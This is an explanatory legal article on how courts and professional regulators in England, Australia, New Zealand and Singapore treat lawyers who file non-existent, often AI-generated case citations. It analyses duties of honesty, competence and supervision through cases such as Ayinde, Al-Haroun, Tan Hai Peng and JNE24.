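Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson considered the matter in May under the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. Forey denied telling Ritchie about a box of photocopies. She also denied using AI for her research, but in a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list of cases in April on the advice of a senior colleague, so nobody could examine it. She also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a county court matter.

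Her lawyers argued that the legal principles in the grounds were sound, and compared the citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The judges thought this missed the point and showed "a worrying lack of insight".

They then considered contempt of court, which in this setting means deliberately interfering with the administration of justice. Carelessness is not enough. The lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. The judges saw two possible explanations:

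- Forey had deliberately included fake citations, which would be a clear contempt.
- She had used generative AI, in which case her denial, in a signed statement of truth, was untruthful and was itself a contempt.

On either explanation, the case met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which requires only that a contempt may have taken place. If she had used AI, the contempt lay in denying it, not in the citations. By that reasoning, a barrister who pasted in AI output, believed it and admitted this at once would not be in contempt. The judges also mentioned that a search engine's AI summary might have supplied the cases without her noticing, though nobody had given them evidence of this. In that case, both the citations and the denial could have been honest.

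The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings against Forey, for five reasons. A short hearing could not easily resolve the disputed facts. Nor could it easily deal with possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her. Ritchie had already criticised her in public and referred her to her regulator. She was very junior and working in difficult circumstances. The judges' main concern was to make lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research. They added that their leniency was not a precedent, and they also referred her to the regulator.

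The judges cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had followed instructions throughout. They had no reason to suspect Amadigwe of deliberately misleading the court, but they found his response to the council's letters inadequate and referred him to the SRA.

### Al-Haroun: a solicitor who trusted his client's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. During a dispute over a deadline, he and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement that relied on legal authorities. Mrs Justice Dias asked a judicial assistant to check the references. Of the 45 the assistant listed, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the supposed quotation or did not support the point. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself.

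Al-Haroun admitted producing the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and trusting them completely. Hussain admitted using his client's research without checking it. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but apparently had not pointed out that the citations were fake.

Dias thought the explanation was either a conscious attempt to mislead or "an unacceptable failure to exercise reasonable diligence". Sharp and Johnson accepted the second. They were satisfied that Hussain had not known the citations were false, partly because a deliberate attempt to fool Dias with a decision attributed to her could never have worked. Because he had not known, the threshold for contempt was not met, and the judges brought no proceedings.

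The judges still referred Hussain and his firm to the SRA, for a "lamentable failure" to check material before giving it to the court. They thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. Paragraph 1.4 of the solicitors' code covers solicitors who allow a client to mislead the court, so it fits these facts well, but the judges did not say Hussain had breached it. They relied on the lawyer's responsibility to make sure citations are accurate.

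Hussain put more false citations before a court than Forey did but fared better. He admitted the error and reported himself to the SRA, and the judges believed him. Neither lawyer had checked the citations, so candour explains the difference in outcome better than checking does.

### The duty the judges stated

In June 2025, Sharp and Johnson based the duty to check partly on the unreliability of free tools such as ChatGPT. Models have improved since then, and a duty based only on their unreliability would weaken as they got better.

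The judges also gave a reason that does not depend on how good the tools are. A lawyer who uses AI, or relies on someone else who has, is in the same position as one who relies on a trainee solicitor, a pupil barrister or an internet search. Even if a trainee is excellent, the lawyer is still responsible for the trainee's work. This also explains why it did not help Hussain that his client had used the AI.

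This duty applies whatever the lawyer believes. The judges said that filing false citations was likely to breach one or more of the rules they had listed, and they did not derive the duty from one particular rule.

### One citation, four states of mind

Suppose a lawyer in each jurisdiction files the El Gendi citation, whose number belongs to an unrelated judgment. The lawyer might know that the case is invented, or suspect it and not care. They might sincerely believe the case is real without checking. Or they might search for the number, find a judgment and not open it.

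| Honesty rule | Knows it is false | Suspects it and does not care | Believes it without checking | Finds the number but does not read the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian solicitors, rule 19.1 | Breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| New Zealand, rule 13.1 | Breach | Breach | No breach, though rule 10.9 may apply | No breach, though rule 10.9 may apply |
| English solicitors, paragraph 1.4 | Breach | Breach | Breach on the wording, but discipline is uncertain | Breach on the wording, but discipline is uncertain |
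| English barristers, rule C3.1 | Breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Singapore, rule 9(2)(a) | Breach | Probably a breach | Unclear | Unclear |

Singapore's entries are the least certain. Tan's reasons for the duty to ensure accuracy apply regardless of what the lawyer believed, so they don't help much in deciding how far rule 9(2)(a) extends.

The lawyer who searched for the number has a stronger claim to an honest belief than the lawyer who did nothing, but the judge is just as badly misled. The honesty rules cannot distinguish a thorough check from a poor one, because they depend on belief. Courts still act on this kind of error. *‘Legal principles are not slogans’* (Neilson, 2025) reported that a federal judge in Australia had referred a Western Australian lawyer to the regulator over four citations that either could not be found or did not seem to match the principles behind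 the client's case.

It can be hard to tell whether a lawyer suspected that a citation was false or believed it was genuine. UK Human Rights Blog (2026) describes the case of "Lawyer A", who ignored an AI system's warnings that the legal provisions it referred to needed checking. The judge could not understand why, but thought the conduct looked more like a serious lack of care and judgment than deliberate dishonesty. A stricter judge might have found it reckless.

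This borderline is likely to move as more lawyers learn that AI systems invent cases. A lawyer who claims in late 2026 never to have heard of the problem will be hard to believe. But recklessness requires an awareness that the particular statement may be untrue, and a lawyer who knows that some AI citations are false may still honestly trust a tool they have used for months without trouble.

### Does a signature imply that the lawyer has checked?

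One argument is that careless lawyers can breach the honesty rules even if they believe every case they cite is real. By signing a submission, they arguably tell the court that they have checked its citations. If they have not checked, they know this is untrue and so knowingly mislead the court.

Ritchie's judgment gives the argument some support, since he said that Forey was professionally responsible for the grounds because she had put her name on them. But being responsible for a document is different from stating that one has checked it. Rule C9.2.b, which covers drafting by English barristers, requires them to consider a contention properly arguable. A barrister's signature is therefore evidence that they held that opinion, but little evidence of what research they did.

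*Al-Haroun* is a greater difficulty. By signing his witness statement, Hussain formally vouched that he believed its contents were true. He knew he had not checked the authorities. If his signature had also meant that he had, he would have knowingly made a false statement to the court, and the judges should at least have considered contempt on that basis. They asked only whether he had realised the citations were fake. Similarly, the review officer saw no dishonesty when the New Zealand lawyer with the wrong invoice description gave the court a document without comparing it with the original.

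The argument holds when a lawyer expressly says that the citations were checked. A practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force from February 2025, required authors who used generative AI for written submissions to verify in the document that the citations existed and were accurate. A solicitor who includes that statement without checking knows it is false and breaches rule 19.1, even if every case turns out to be real. New Zealand's rule 2.5 has a similar effect on certificates. Without such a statement, carelessly signing a document that contains false citations is not in itself dishonest.

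Apart from the English solicitors' code, read literally, the honesty rules do not clearly cover a lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real, so they cannot support a general duty to check citations. Judges and professional bodies tend to rely on competence instead. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, tells them that misleading the court inadvertently would still be "incompetent and grossly negligent". In Australia, Justice Walker referred a solicitor to the regulator for citing cases that did not exist and quotations that did not appear in real ones. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI*, the judge said the work fell below the diligence the public can expect of a reasonably competent lawyer, but did not accuse the solicitor of lying.

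## How competence and supervision become a duty to check

A lawyer who believes an invented case is real can still breach the rules on competence, because those rules concern how well the lawyer did the work. Supervision rules extend that standard to work the lawyer delegates.

### What the rules require

| Lawyers | Competence | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Australian solicitors | Rule 4.1.3: deliver legal services competently, diligently and reasonably promptly | Rule 37: the solicitor responsible for a matter must reasonably supervise the staff who work on it |
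| New Zealand lawyers | Rule 3: act competently, promptly and with reasonable care when serving a client | Rules 11 and 11.1: run the practice so that it meets its duties to courts and clients, with competent supervision of staff |
| English solicitors | Paragraph 3.2: give clients a competent and timely service | Paragraph 3.5: stay accountable for work done through others, and supervise it effectively |
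| English barristers | Core Duty 7: give each client a competent standard of work and service | Rule C20: take personal responsibility for one's own work |
| Singapore lawyers | Rule 5(2)(c): serve the client with reasonable diligence and competence | Rule 32: properly supervise the staff who work under them |

None of these rules depends on what the lawyer knew. In *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (2026), Justice S Mohan of the Singapore High Court made the same point about the duty to the court. A solicitor who uses generative AI without verifying the output is responsible to the court for any resulting misuse, even if the solicitor did not know that such tools invent cases. The duty is therefore broader than a rule against recklessness, which would not cover a solicitor unaware of the risk.

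Another difficulty is that the competence rules in the table concern service to a client, apart from the Australian rule, which covers legal services in general. If a judge accepts the El Gendi citation and the homeless client wins, the lawyer has been careless, but the people harmed are the council and later litigants, so "poor service to the client" is an odd description of the wrong. The duty of competence therefore sets an objective standard, but it lacks the priority that the codes give to the duty to the court.

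Some rules help to link competence and supervision to the duty to the court. New Zealand's rule 11 ties the running of a practice to that duty. In England, paragraph 2.4 of the solicitors' code allows only properly arguable submissions, and paragraph 2.6 forbids wasting the court's time. Neither paragraph mentions the solicitor's state of mind.

Judges have linked supervision to the duty to the court more directly. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) dealt with false citations in two immigration matters ("UK" is the initials of an anonymous appellant). The three judges said that regulated lawyers owe their primary duty to the court and the tribunal, and do not meet it if they fail to supervise colleagues for whom they are responsible. On that view, poor supervision breaches the primary duty whether or not the client is harmed.

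### How professional bodies apply the rules to AI

The professional bodies have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI instead of writing new ones. Some of their documents are much more binding than others.

The strongest source is the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to solicitors dated 17 August. The regulator reasons that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however it was produced. It cites paragraph 3.2 on competence and paragraph 3.5 on supervision, and warns that supervisors may breach their duties if false citations reach a court without adequate review. It also cites paragraph 3.6, which requires solicitors to ensure that the people they manage are competent and up to date.

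Although a warning notice is not a conduct rule, the SRA takes it into account when exercising its powers. The SRA also tells solicitors that they risk disciplinary action if they fail to have proper regard to the notice. It received 42 reports of possible AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026). Some of those were about confidentiality, so fewer than 42 were about false citations.

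The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors but does not regulate them, has a guide called *Generative AI – the essentials*. Departing from the guide is not in itself grounds for disciplining a solicitor. The Law Society's vice-president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the SRA's notice as a reminder of how solicitors' existing responsibility to act in the client's best interests applies in practice.

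The New Zealand Law Society's *Generative AI guidance for lawyers* adapts the guide and adds New Zealand's own rules. The Society advises lawyers, at a minimum, to check facts and the accuracy and relevance of citations, and to make sure that supervised staff use generative AI only with permission and tell their supervisor when they do. It identifies rule 3 as the relevant rule for incompetent use. Lawyers who run their own practices also risk breaching rules 11 and 11.1 if they do not monitor or check the use of AI, or if staff use it without authority.

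The New Zealand guidance is meant to assist lawyers and does not bind them, although the body that wrote it also regulates the profession. Its examples of well-known tools are dated and include Bing Chat and Google Bard, names that Microsoft and Google have since dropped.

On 18 May, the Bar Standards Board (2026) introduced guidance for English barristers on how the existing duties in its Handbook apply to AI. The guidance lists Core Duty 7 among those duties, and one part covers a barrister's responsibilities when solicitors, clients or others use AI. It is not binding in the way a rule is, but it makes it harder to argue that a competent barrister would not have known to check.

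The other document is the Bar Council's note on generative AI, revised in November 2025. According to the Bar Council's list of changes, the revised note covers language-model tools made for lawyers as well as general ones. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the note as a statement of current professional expectations, not formal guidance from the regulator.

In Australia, the regulators' joint statement of December 2024 is still the main guidance for the Uniform Law states. It includes competent and diligent service under rule 4 among the duties that apply when a solicitor uses AI. The statement adds no rule, but a solicitor who ignores it can expect the regulators to interpret rule 4 as the statement does.

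In September 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Law published a draft guide to generative AI in the legal sector for consultation. The guide is built around professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency, and it leaves lawyers responsible for their final work. It is not part of the conduct rules, and Singapore's judges have relied instead on the courts' own guide, which sets out the consequences of misuse.

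Non-binding guidance can still change what a rule requires in practice. Competence is judged by what a reasonably competent lawyer would do, which depends partly on what lawyers generally know. Each new notice makes it easier for a tribunal to find that a competent lawyer would have checked the citations, and so to find a breach of the rule itself.

### Is AI output like a trainee's draft?

In *Ayinde*, the High Court connected AI to the existing supervision rules by putting a lawyer who uses it in the same position as one who relies on a trainee. The Upper Tribunal said more bluntly that it makes no real difference whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT inserted the false citation, because the lawyer in charge has to catch it.

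Read literally, the supervision rules do not fit AI tools. Rule 37 covers employees, and paragraph 3.5 covers "others providing legal services", a phrase that is hard to apply to software, which has no legal personality. The SRA therefore relies on the solicitor's own accountability for the AI's output and applies paragraph 3.5 to the people who operate the AI. Comparing AI to a trainee is an analogy, useful only as far as the two are alike.

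A supervisor who asks a trainee where a case came from will usually expose any mistake, but asking AI software can produce more convincing detail about a case that doesn't exist. The Upper Tribunal saw this with *Horleston*, an invented case that an immigration adviser had cited. When the judges asked Google's AI about it several times in slightly different words, it named different panels of Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided the case. Each judge it named could plausibly have been sitting at the time.

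A trainee also has a career to lose. The Bar Council's revised note points out that language models have no conscience. Regulators can discipline a dishonest trainee, and a trainee criticised for a careless citation will probably be more careful next time. This difference can be smaller in practice because juniors may leave their firms before judges ask questions, as did those who drafted the false citations in *Tan Hai Peng* and in one of the Upper Tribunal's cases. Neither gave evidence in person.

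The most important difference is that a weak trainee may misread a case or miss a better one, but rarely invents one, complete with a neutral citation, as AI tools can. Supervisors have learned to look for signs of human weakness, such as clumsy writing or a confused argument, but AI output often has neither.

In the 2026 High Court case *Cork v Smith*, a newly qualified solicitor at the large firm Pinsent Masons, referred to as Lawyer A, used the firm's internal AI tool to write to the court. Lawyer A ignored an AI system's warnings. Two lawyers senior to Lawyer A checked the first draft and approved it within about two hours without knowing that AI had written it, the Law Gazette reported. The judge found that they had not intended to mislead the court and that Lawyer A had apparently not been candid with them. He said the tool wrote like an "intelligent human being" while being "plainly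 wrong", according to the New Law Journal.

The supervisors in *Cork* read the draft for sense, as supervisors of trainees commonly do. That would probably have caught a muddled argument, but it could not reveal a false authority. The judge said Lawyer A had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court*. The trainee analogy therefore understates the care that AI output needs if lawyers take it to mean that their usual review is enough.

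Comparing AI output to an associate's draft also suggests that lawyers could check less as they come to trust a tool, since supervision normally lightens as trust grows. The courts have not accepted this argument, and Mohan's duty covers every authority, "without exception". The argument is that a partner who has worked with a good associate for five years may check only the difficult parts of a draft, so a lawyer whose tool has been reliable for a year might reasonably check only a sample of its citations. The SRA's recommendation of a proportionate, risk-based approach to AI could be read as support for this.

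So the supervision analogy establishes who is responsible when a citation is false, but not how much checking is enough. The courts' strict standard must come from the duty to the court, since ordinary supervision would often permit less checking.

### Tan Hai Peng: two solicitors, a paralegal and no check

Tan Thuan Teck had lent money to four brothers. After he died, his sons sued the brothers in Singapore, in *Tan Hai Peng*, to recover what they said was still owed. The brothers' closing submissions, filed in July 2025, cited two cases that do not exist. One combined the name of a real case with the citation number of a different real case, and the other was entirely invented. Both concerned which side had to prove whether the lender was exempt from the moneylending legislation, a central issue in the trial.

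Goh Peck San, the brothers' counsel on record, had engaged another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, to help research and draft the submissions. Sidhu said that a paralegal at his firm had done the initial research and written the first draft. He read it "about twice" and made only minor corrections to the grammar and typing. Because of time pressure and his workload, Goh then filed the submissions without verifying the two cases.

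Both solicitors missed chances to catch the problem. Goh told Sidhu by WhatsApp that he could not find certain authorities online. Sidhu replied that he could not find them either and advised against relying on them. He also realised that two cases he had sent Goh did not support the argument, but forgot to say so. The invented cases stayed in the submissions, and the sons' lawyers found them.

The court had to write several times to get a reasonably full account. Goh first attributed the cases to a fellow solicitor, whom he did not name. After the court asked for a name, Sidhu pointed to the paralegal, who had left in early July and did not answer his messages. Sidhu also said he had told all his staff not to use ChatGPT or any other AI tool for work. Neither solicitor could confirm whether the paralegal had used an AI tool, though Mohan thought this was plainly the most likely explanation.

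Mohan held that Goh, as counsel on record, had a "non-delegable" duty to check the submissions for omissions and errors. By signing them, Goh took personal responsibility for their contents. The two cases were also missing from the accompanying bundle of authorities, which should have alerted him. He should have looked for them and, if he could not find them, removed them from the submissions.

"Non-delegable" here still allows counsel to get help with research. Goh was free to engage Sidhu, and Sidhu was free to use a paralegal for some of the work, but neither could pass on responsibility for the result.

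Sidhu could not shift responsibility to the paralegal or to Goh. In Mohan's view, a paralegal is not qualified to prepare written submissions independently, so Sidhu was responsible for supervising the work and verifying the authorities. Sidhu's instruction not to use AI did not help him, because the false cases had passed through his firm unnoticed and he did not know how they had got there. Mohan called this a lax system of control and supervision. Sidhu also said that his firm's database held real authorities for the same principles, but Mohan thought this missed the point.

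The orders followed the same reasoning. The two solicitors had proposed to pay $1,500 between them, and Sidhu had offered to cover Goh's share. Mohan refused the offer and ordered each to pay $5,000 personally, because holding only one of them accountable would downplay the other's failings. He accepted that neither had acted intentionally.

The judgment is strong authority that every solicitor in the chain remains responsible for checking, but weaker evidence about the conduct rules. Mohan mentioned the Professional Conduct Rules in general, as something a lawyer risks breaching, but based the duty on counsel's role, the signature and the status of an officer of the court, not on rule 5(2)(c) or rule 32. He held that it made no difference whether AI had produced the cases.

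### Pasuengos: a junior and a principal

In *Pasuengos v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)*, decided in February 2026, the judge referred both solicitors to their regulator even though everyone had accepted responsibility. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*, a collection of overseas decisions compiled by the Society's librarians, summarises the judgment.

An applicant asked the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia to overturn a tribunal's decision. The written submissions cited three cases that a junior solicitor had taken from an AI-assisted Google search. Before the final hearing, the Minister's side found that the cases did not exist, and the applicant's barrister confirmed it. The junior explained that nobody had checked the material against a legal database such as AustLII, a free collection of Australian judgments, or the commercial services LexisNexis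 and Westlaw.

The principal solicitor accepted responsibility for failing to verify the cases. Both solicitors apologised and described new checking procedures and further training. Judge Arran Gerrard did not think checking the citations alone would have been enough, because the main failure was that nobody had reviewed and assessed the authorities the research produced. He was also concerned that the solicitors seemed unaware of how much diligence the work required. He used *Ayinde* to illustrate the duty of diligence on people who supervise juniors or are ultimately responsible for a matter.

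Gerrard referred both solicitors to South Australia's Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner. Snatch (2026) reported in *Hallucinations* that he did not name them because they had been candid. A referral asks a regulator to investigate, so it is not a finding that the principal broke the supervision rule. But it shows that a principal who did none of the research can be referred along with the junior who did it.

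Mondaq's *AI in the courtroom* describes an earlier Australian case in which a solicitor said that a paralegal had used AI on court documents without her knowledge. The court rejected the excuse. Neilson (2025), in *Solicitor, 2 counsel referred to regulator for AI use*, reported what appears to be the same case, in which the court referred the solicitor and the two barristers named on the documents to their regulators and ordered the solicitor to pay $10,000 in costs.

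Ignorance of a junior's methods is a poor defence for an obvious reason. If it worked, supervisors who asked fewer questions would be safer.

### When the supervisor is more to blame

The Upper Tribunal held that a supervisor who fails to keep false cases out of a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Both let down the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help a less experienced lawyer develop.

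The case concerned Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay in the United Kingdom. Her solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, filed twenty pages of grounds, and a judge could not find four of the authorities as cited. Rasheed said that a part-time trainee, Waheed Malik, had drafted the grounds under his supervision, relying on an old template, practitioners' blogs and personal notes. He said he had not checked them because his own mother was ill.

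Under questioning, Rasheed changed that account. He described Malik as a "very junior caseworker", but Malik turned out to be his brother, who had practised law in Pakistan. The medical evidence showed that their mother was in hospital in August, but Rasheed had filed the claim in June. He could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on. A spreadsheet that he said recorded who had worked on each case had no entry for Munir's case.

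Rasheed was also his firm's compliance officer, the person who must take all reasonable steps to ensure the firm follows the SRA's rules. He told the judges that staff had no means of using AI at work. They replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, and concluded that he had never warned his staff about AI. They referred him to the SRA, partly because of their concerns about his evidence.

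The Upper Tribunal's comparison is sensible on these facts, but *Cork* is a harder case. Lawyer A's supervisors did read the draft, and Lawyer A was apparently not candid with them about how it was produced. The judge criticised all three for not being alert to the dangers of AI research but was hardest on Lawyer A, the junior. The Upper Tribunal said only that a supervisor is "likely" to be more culpable, which allows for exceptions such as a supervisor whom a junior has misled.

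Its extra reason also applies only to people, because correcting a chatbot's draft, unlike correcting a trainee's, usually doesn't help to train a future colleague. Failing to check AI output directly is therefore the lesser fault on the tribunal's scale, even though the same false case reaches the judge.

### What firm leaders must do

The High Court in *Ayinde* extended responsibility beyond the supervisors of a particular case. It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from individual leaders, such as managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers. Those measures must ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and complies with their duties to the court when using AI. The judges added that courts could ask in future cases whether leaders had taken these measures.

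An Australian appeal court quoted the passage in *Helmold v Mariya (No 2)* in September 2025, and Mohan adopted its closing words for every advocate and solicitor in Singapore.

The rules for English solicitors' firms already support a duty to check. The code for firms requires effective governance and systems for supervising clients' matters, and a separate SRA rule requires that someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years supervise regulated work. The SRA rewrote its supervision guidance in June 2026 and added a part on AI. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an example from the guidance in which a solicitor supervises ten paralegals but reviews their work only every few months, which the SRA would not regard as effective supervision.

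A court can find that the firm is mainly at fault. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, a county court case from October 2025, a law firm had filed an application that cited fictitious cases. An administrative staff member had signed it with a solicitor's initials, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. The judge saw this as a failure of management more than of the individual solicitor. He ordered the firm to pay costs and did not refer the solicitor to the SRA.

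Australian courts expect much the same of the solicitor on the court record. In a March 2026 migration case, Judge Given held that the solicitor on the record was ultimately liable for the lapses of a solicitor he employed and also had to make sure the practice's systems worked. Neilson reported the decision in *No-show solicitor frustrates senior judge by leaving colleague to take responsibility*.

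Banning AI is not enough. Sidhu had forbidden it, and the immigration adviser who cited *Horleston* had a policy against using it for legal arguments. The adviser's best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. According to the textbook chapter *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*, documents in *Murray v Victoria*, a 2025 Australian native title case, cited anthropological and historical reports that did not exist, and the junior solicitor said she had prepared the footnotes with Google Scholar. Providing an approved tool is not enough either, because Lawyer A was using one.

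A ban is also unrealistic now that so many lawyers use AI. More than half the participants in a 2025 survey by the Law Society of Western Australia had adopted it in their practice, and the safeguard they used most was a check by a lawyer. Leaders should therefore decide who checks each document and make sure that person has the time.

Supervision is harder in barristers' chambers, because most barristers are self-employed and a head of chambers is not their employer. The Bar Standards Board's guidance covers standards for managing AI in chambers, but rule C20 still leaves each barrister personally responsible for their work. A head of chambers can therefore set a policy and offer training, but has no say over what a colleague files.

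## How public confidence is used to justify the duty

The competence rules mostly protect clients, but a false citation also harms opponents, judges and people outside the case. Judges usually describe this wider harm as damage to public confidence in lawyers and courts. The codes in all four jurisdictions protect that confidence in some form.

### What the codes protect

Australia's provision is the most detailed. Rule 5.1 of the solicitors' rules, in the Law Council of Australia's July 2026 compilation, bans conduct inside or outside practice that is likely, "to a material degree", to prejudice the administration of justice, reduce public confidence in it, or bring the profession into disrepute. The test is the conduct's likely effect, so a solicitor can breach the rule without meaning harm. But the effect must be material, which would probably exclude a real case cited with the wrong page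 number.

In England and Wales, Principle 2 of the SRA's Principles requires solicitors to uphold public trust and confidence in their profession and in legal services. Under the SRA's guidance on public trust, a solicitor can breach this principle without being dishonest or lacking integrity. The regulator will act over conduct that would diminish the public's trust "if they knew it was done by a solicitor", so it doesn't have to show that anybody's trust has fallen. Core Duty 5 similarly forbids barristers to behave in a way likely to diminish the public's trust in them or their profession.

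Section 3 of New Zealand's Lawyers and Conveyancers Act 2006, in the version on New Zealand Legislation, lists maintaining public confidence in legal services as the first of the Act's purposes. A purpose does not bind lawyers as a rule does, but under section 3 the Act sets out lawyers' fundamental obligations in order to achieve its purposes. One of those obligations is to facilitate the administration of justice, so this duty is partly a means of maintaining public confidence.

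New Zealand's conduct rules deal with disrepute less directly than Australia's do. The preface to the New Zealand Law Society's rules makes every lawyer responsible for preserving the profession's integrity and reputation, and rule 11 requires lawyers to run their practices in a way that preserves that reputation. Under section 7 of the Lawyers and Conveyancers Act 2006, conduct in practice is misconduct if lawyers of good standing would reasonably regard it as disgraceful or dishonourable, so the test depends on the opinion of other lawyers rather than the public.

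Singapore ties public confidence most closely to the court, because rule 4(b) makes the profession's standing part of the paramount duty. The Legal Profession Act 1966 also allows lawyers to be disciplined for misconduct unbefitting an officer of the Supreme Court or a member of an honourable profession. Tan described these standards as binding obligations meant to preserve public trust.

### Bolton and the reputation of the profession

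English lawyers usually trace the public confidence justification to *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), a Court of Appeal decision about a solicitor's punishment. A disciplinary tribunal had suspended him for two years for misapplying client money in a house purchase, although it did not find him dishonest. A lower court thought this too harsh and fined him instead.

Sir Thomas Bingham, later Lord Bingham, thought the lower court should not have interfered. In a passage partly quoted in Celebar's *Legal Services*, a study text for law examinations, he said that the most fundamental purpose of disciplinary orders was to maintain the profession's reputation. He wanted the public to be able to trust every solicitor "to the ends of the earth". He said the profession's reputation matters more than the fortunes of any one member, and that solicitors accept this in return for membership.

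In *Bolton*, Bingham explained why an apology or a good record counts for less before a disciplinary tribunal than it might before a criminal court. He did not explain what solicitors must do, because nobody doubted that they must look after client money. Judges who use public confidence to justify a duty to check citations go further than Bingham did, so they need to show how an unchecked citation damages that confidence.

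### Mata v. Avianca and JNE24

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan gave an early list of the harms of citing fake cases. His decision was in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. One of the claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting court filing cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also produced. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

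Castel wrote that the opponent wastes time and money exposing the deception, the court loses time it needs for other work, and the client may lose arguments that rest on real precedents. He was also concerned for the judges whose names appeared on opinions they never wrote and the companies that ChatGPT had falsely accused. He said that fake opinions promote cynicism about lawyers and courts, and that someone might later defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

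Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia cited the case in *Murray v State of Victoria* (2025), the native title case with false footnotes.

The best-known Australian list is in *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, from August 2025, in which Judge Arran Gerrard referred a Western Australian lawyer to the regulator over four citations. The lawyer's client wanted the Federal Circuit and Family Court to review a migration decision. The problem came to light in June, when the court received amended submissions and a chain of emails between the lawyer and the Minister's solicitors. Neilson reported that, at the next hearing, the lawyer said he had found the cases through the internet, books and articles and must have made a mistake in applying them.

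Gerrard did not accept this and ordered the lawyer to explain in an affidavit how he had produced the submissions. The lawyer admitted that he had used Anthropic's Claude for research and Microsoft's Copilot to validate Claude's output, according to Information Age. He said he had failed to check the citations in legal databases because he wrongly assumed that AI output would be reliable.

The client dropped the case two weeks before the final hearing, and Snatch reported that Gerrard was unhappy about the timing. The lawyer reimbursed his client in full, and Gerrard ordered him to pay $8,371.30 in costs personally. But the judge left him unnamed because of his candour, embarrassment and apology.

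Gerrard called the attraction of AI for legal research "a dangerous mirage", but said that his court was not hostile to the technology and that the fault lay in putting false authorities before the court. He set out the dangers in a paragraph that Justice Mohan of the Singapore High Court later quoted in full in *Tan Hai Peng*.

### From a false citation to lost trust

#### The court may decide wrongly

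Gerrard wrote that if nobody notices a false case, the court may be embarrassed and the administration of justice compromised. How likely this is depends on the citation's role in the argument. The two invented cases in *Tan Hai Peng* concerned the burden of proof, which Mohan had expressly directed both sides to address. In Tan's case, Tan accepted that the invented authority had not affected the result, because it supported a principle that nobody seriously disputed and the other side dropped the defence it was meant to answer.

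Lawyers or judges caught the citations in all these cases before they could do this kind of damage. But in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that do not exist.

#### Later judgments may repeat the false case

Judges and lawyers treat earlier judgments as reliable, so a false case that gets into one judgment may be repeated in others. Gerrard feared that this could produce a line of cases based on a falsehood. Something similar happened on a small scale in a Victorian murder case in 2025. A defence lawyer filed submissions with invented cases and inaccurate quotations from a speech in parliament, and the prosecutors based their own submissions on the same material without checking it, Information Age reported. The defence lawyer's corrected version referred to legislation that does not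 exist.

Some judges now leave the names of invented cases out of their judgments. In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia removed the name and citation of a case they suspected AI had invented. *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations* quotes their explanation that they wanted to stop AI systems with access to the judgment from spreading it. Tan followed their example, and Mohan called the two invented cases "Case A" and "Case B".

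When a court leaves an invented case name out of its judgment, a lawyer who later searches for that name will not find the judgment that exposed it. English judges printed the El Gendi citation, and New Zealand's Supreme Court prints invented names in footnotes that explain what is wrong with each. A model trained on those footnotes could repeat a name without the explanation, but a person who reads one learns that the case is false. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

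#### Opponents and judges lose time

Lost time is the easiest harm to prove. The opposing lawyers in *Tan Hai Peng* gave the court an estimate of the cost of looking for the two cases and dealing with the issue. But courts can usually compensate for this by ordering the lawyer at fault to pay, and many ordinary mistakes also waste time. Tan thought the damage to the public's view of the profession was "even more pernicious" than the lost time and money.

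#### The client loses out

Gerrard pointed out that a lawyer's incompetence can undermine a good case once somebody discovers the false citations. The client suffers most directly. Gerrard connected this to the profession's reputation, because clients may feel aggrieved if they paid for a lawyer and received only an "amateurish and perfunctory online search". This is the most concrete statement about reputation in these judgments because it identifies whose trust is at risk and why those people would be right to feel let down.

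#### The public doubts lawyers and courts

The step from these harms to a general loss of confidence is the hardest to establish. The two gravest harms on Gerrard's list, a compromised decision and a damaged reputation, seldom come from the same citation. A false citation that nobody catches may mislead the judge, but it does not reduce public trust because the public does not hear about it. If somebody catches the citation, it may make the news, but by then it will rarely affect the decision.

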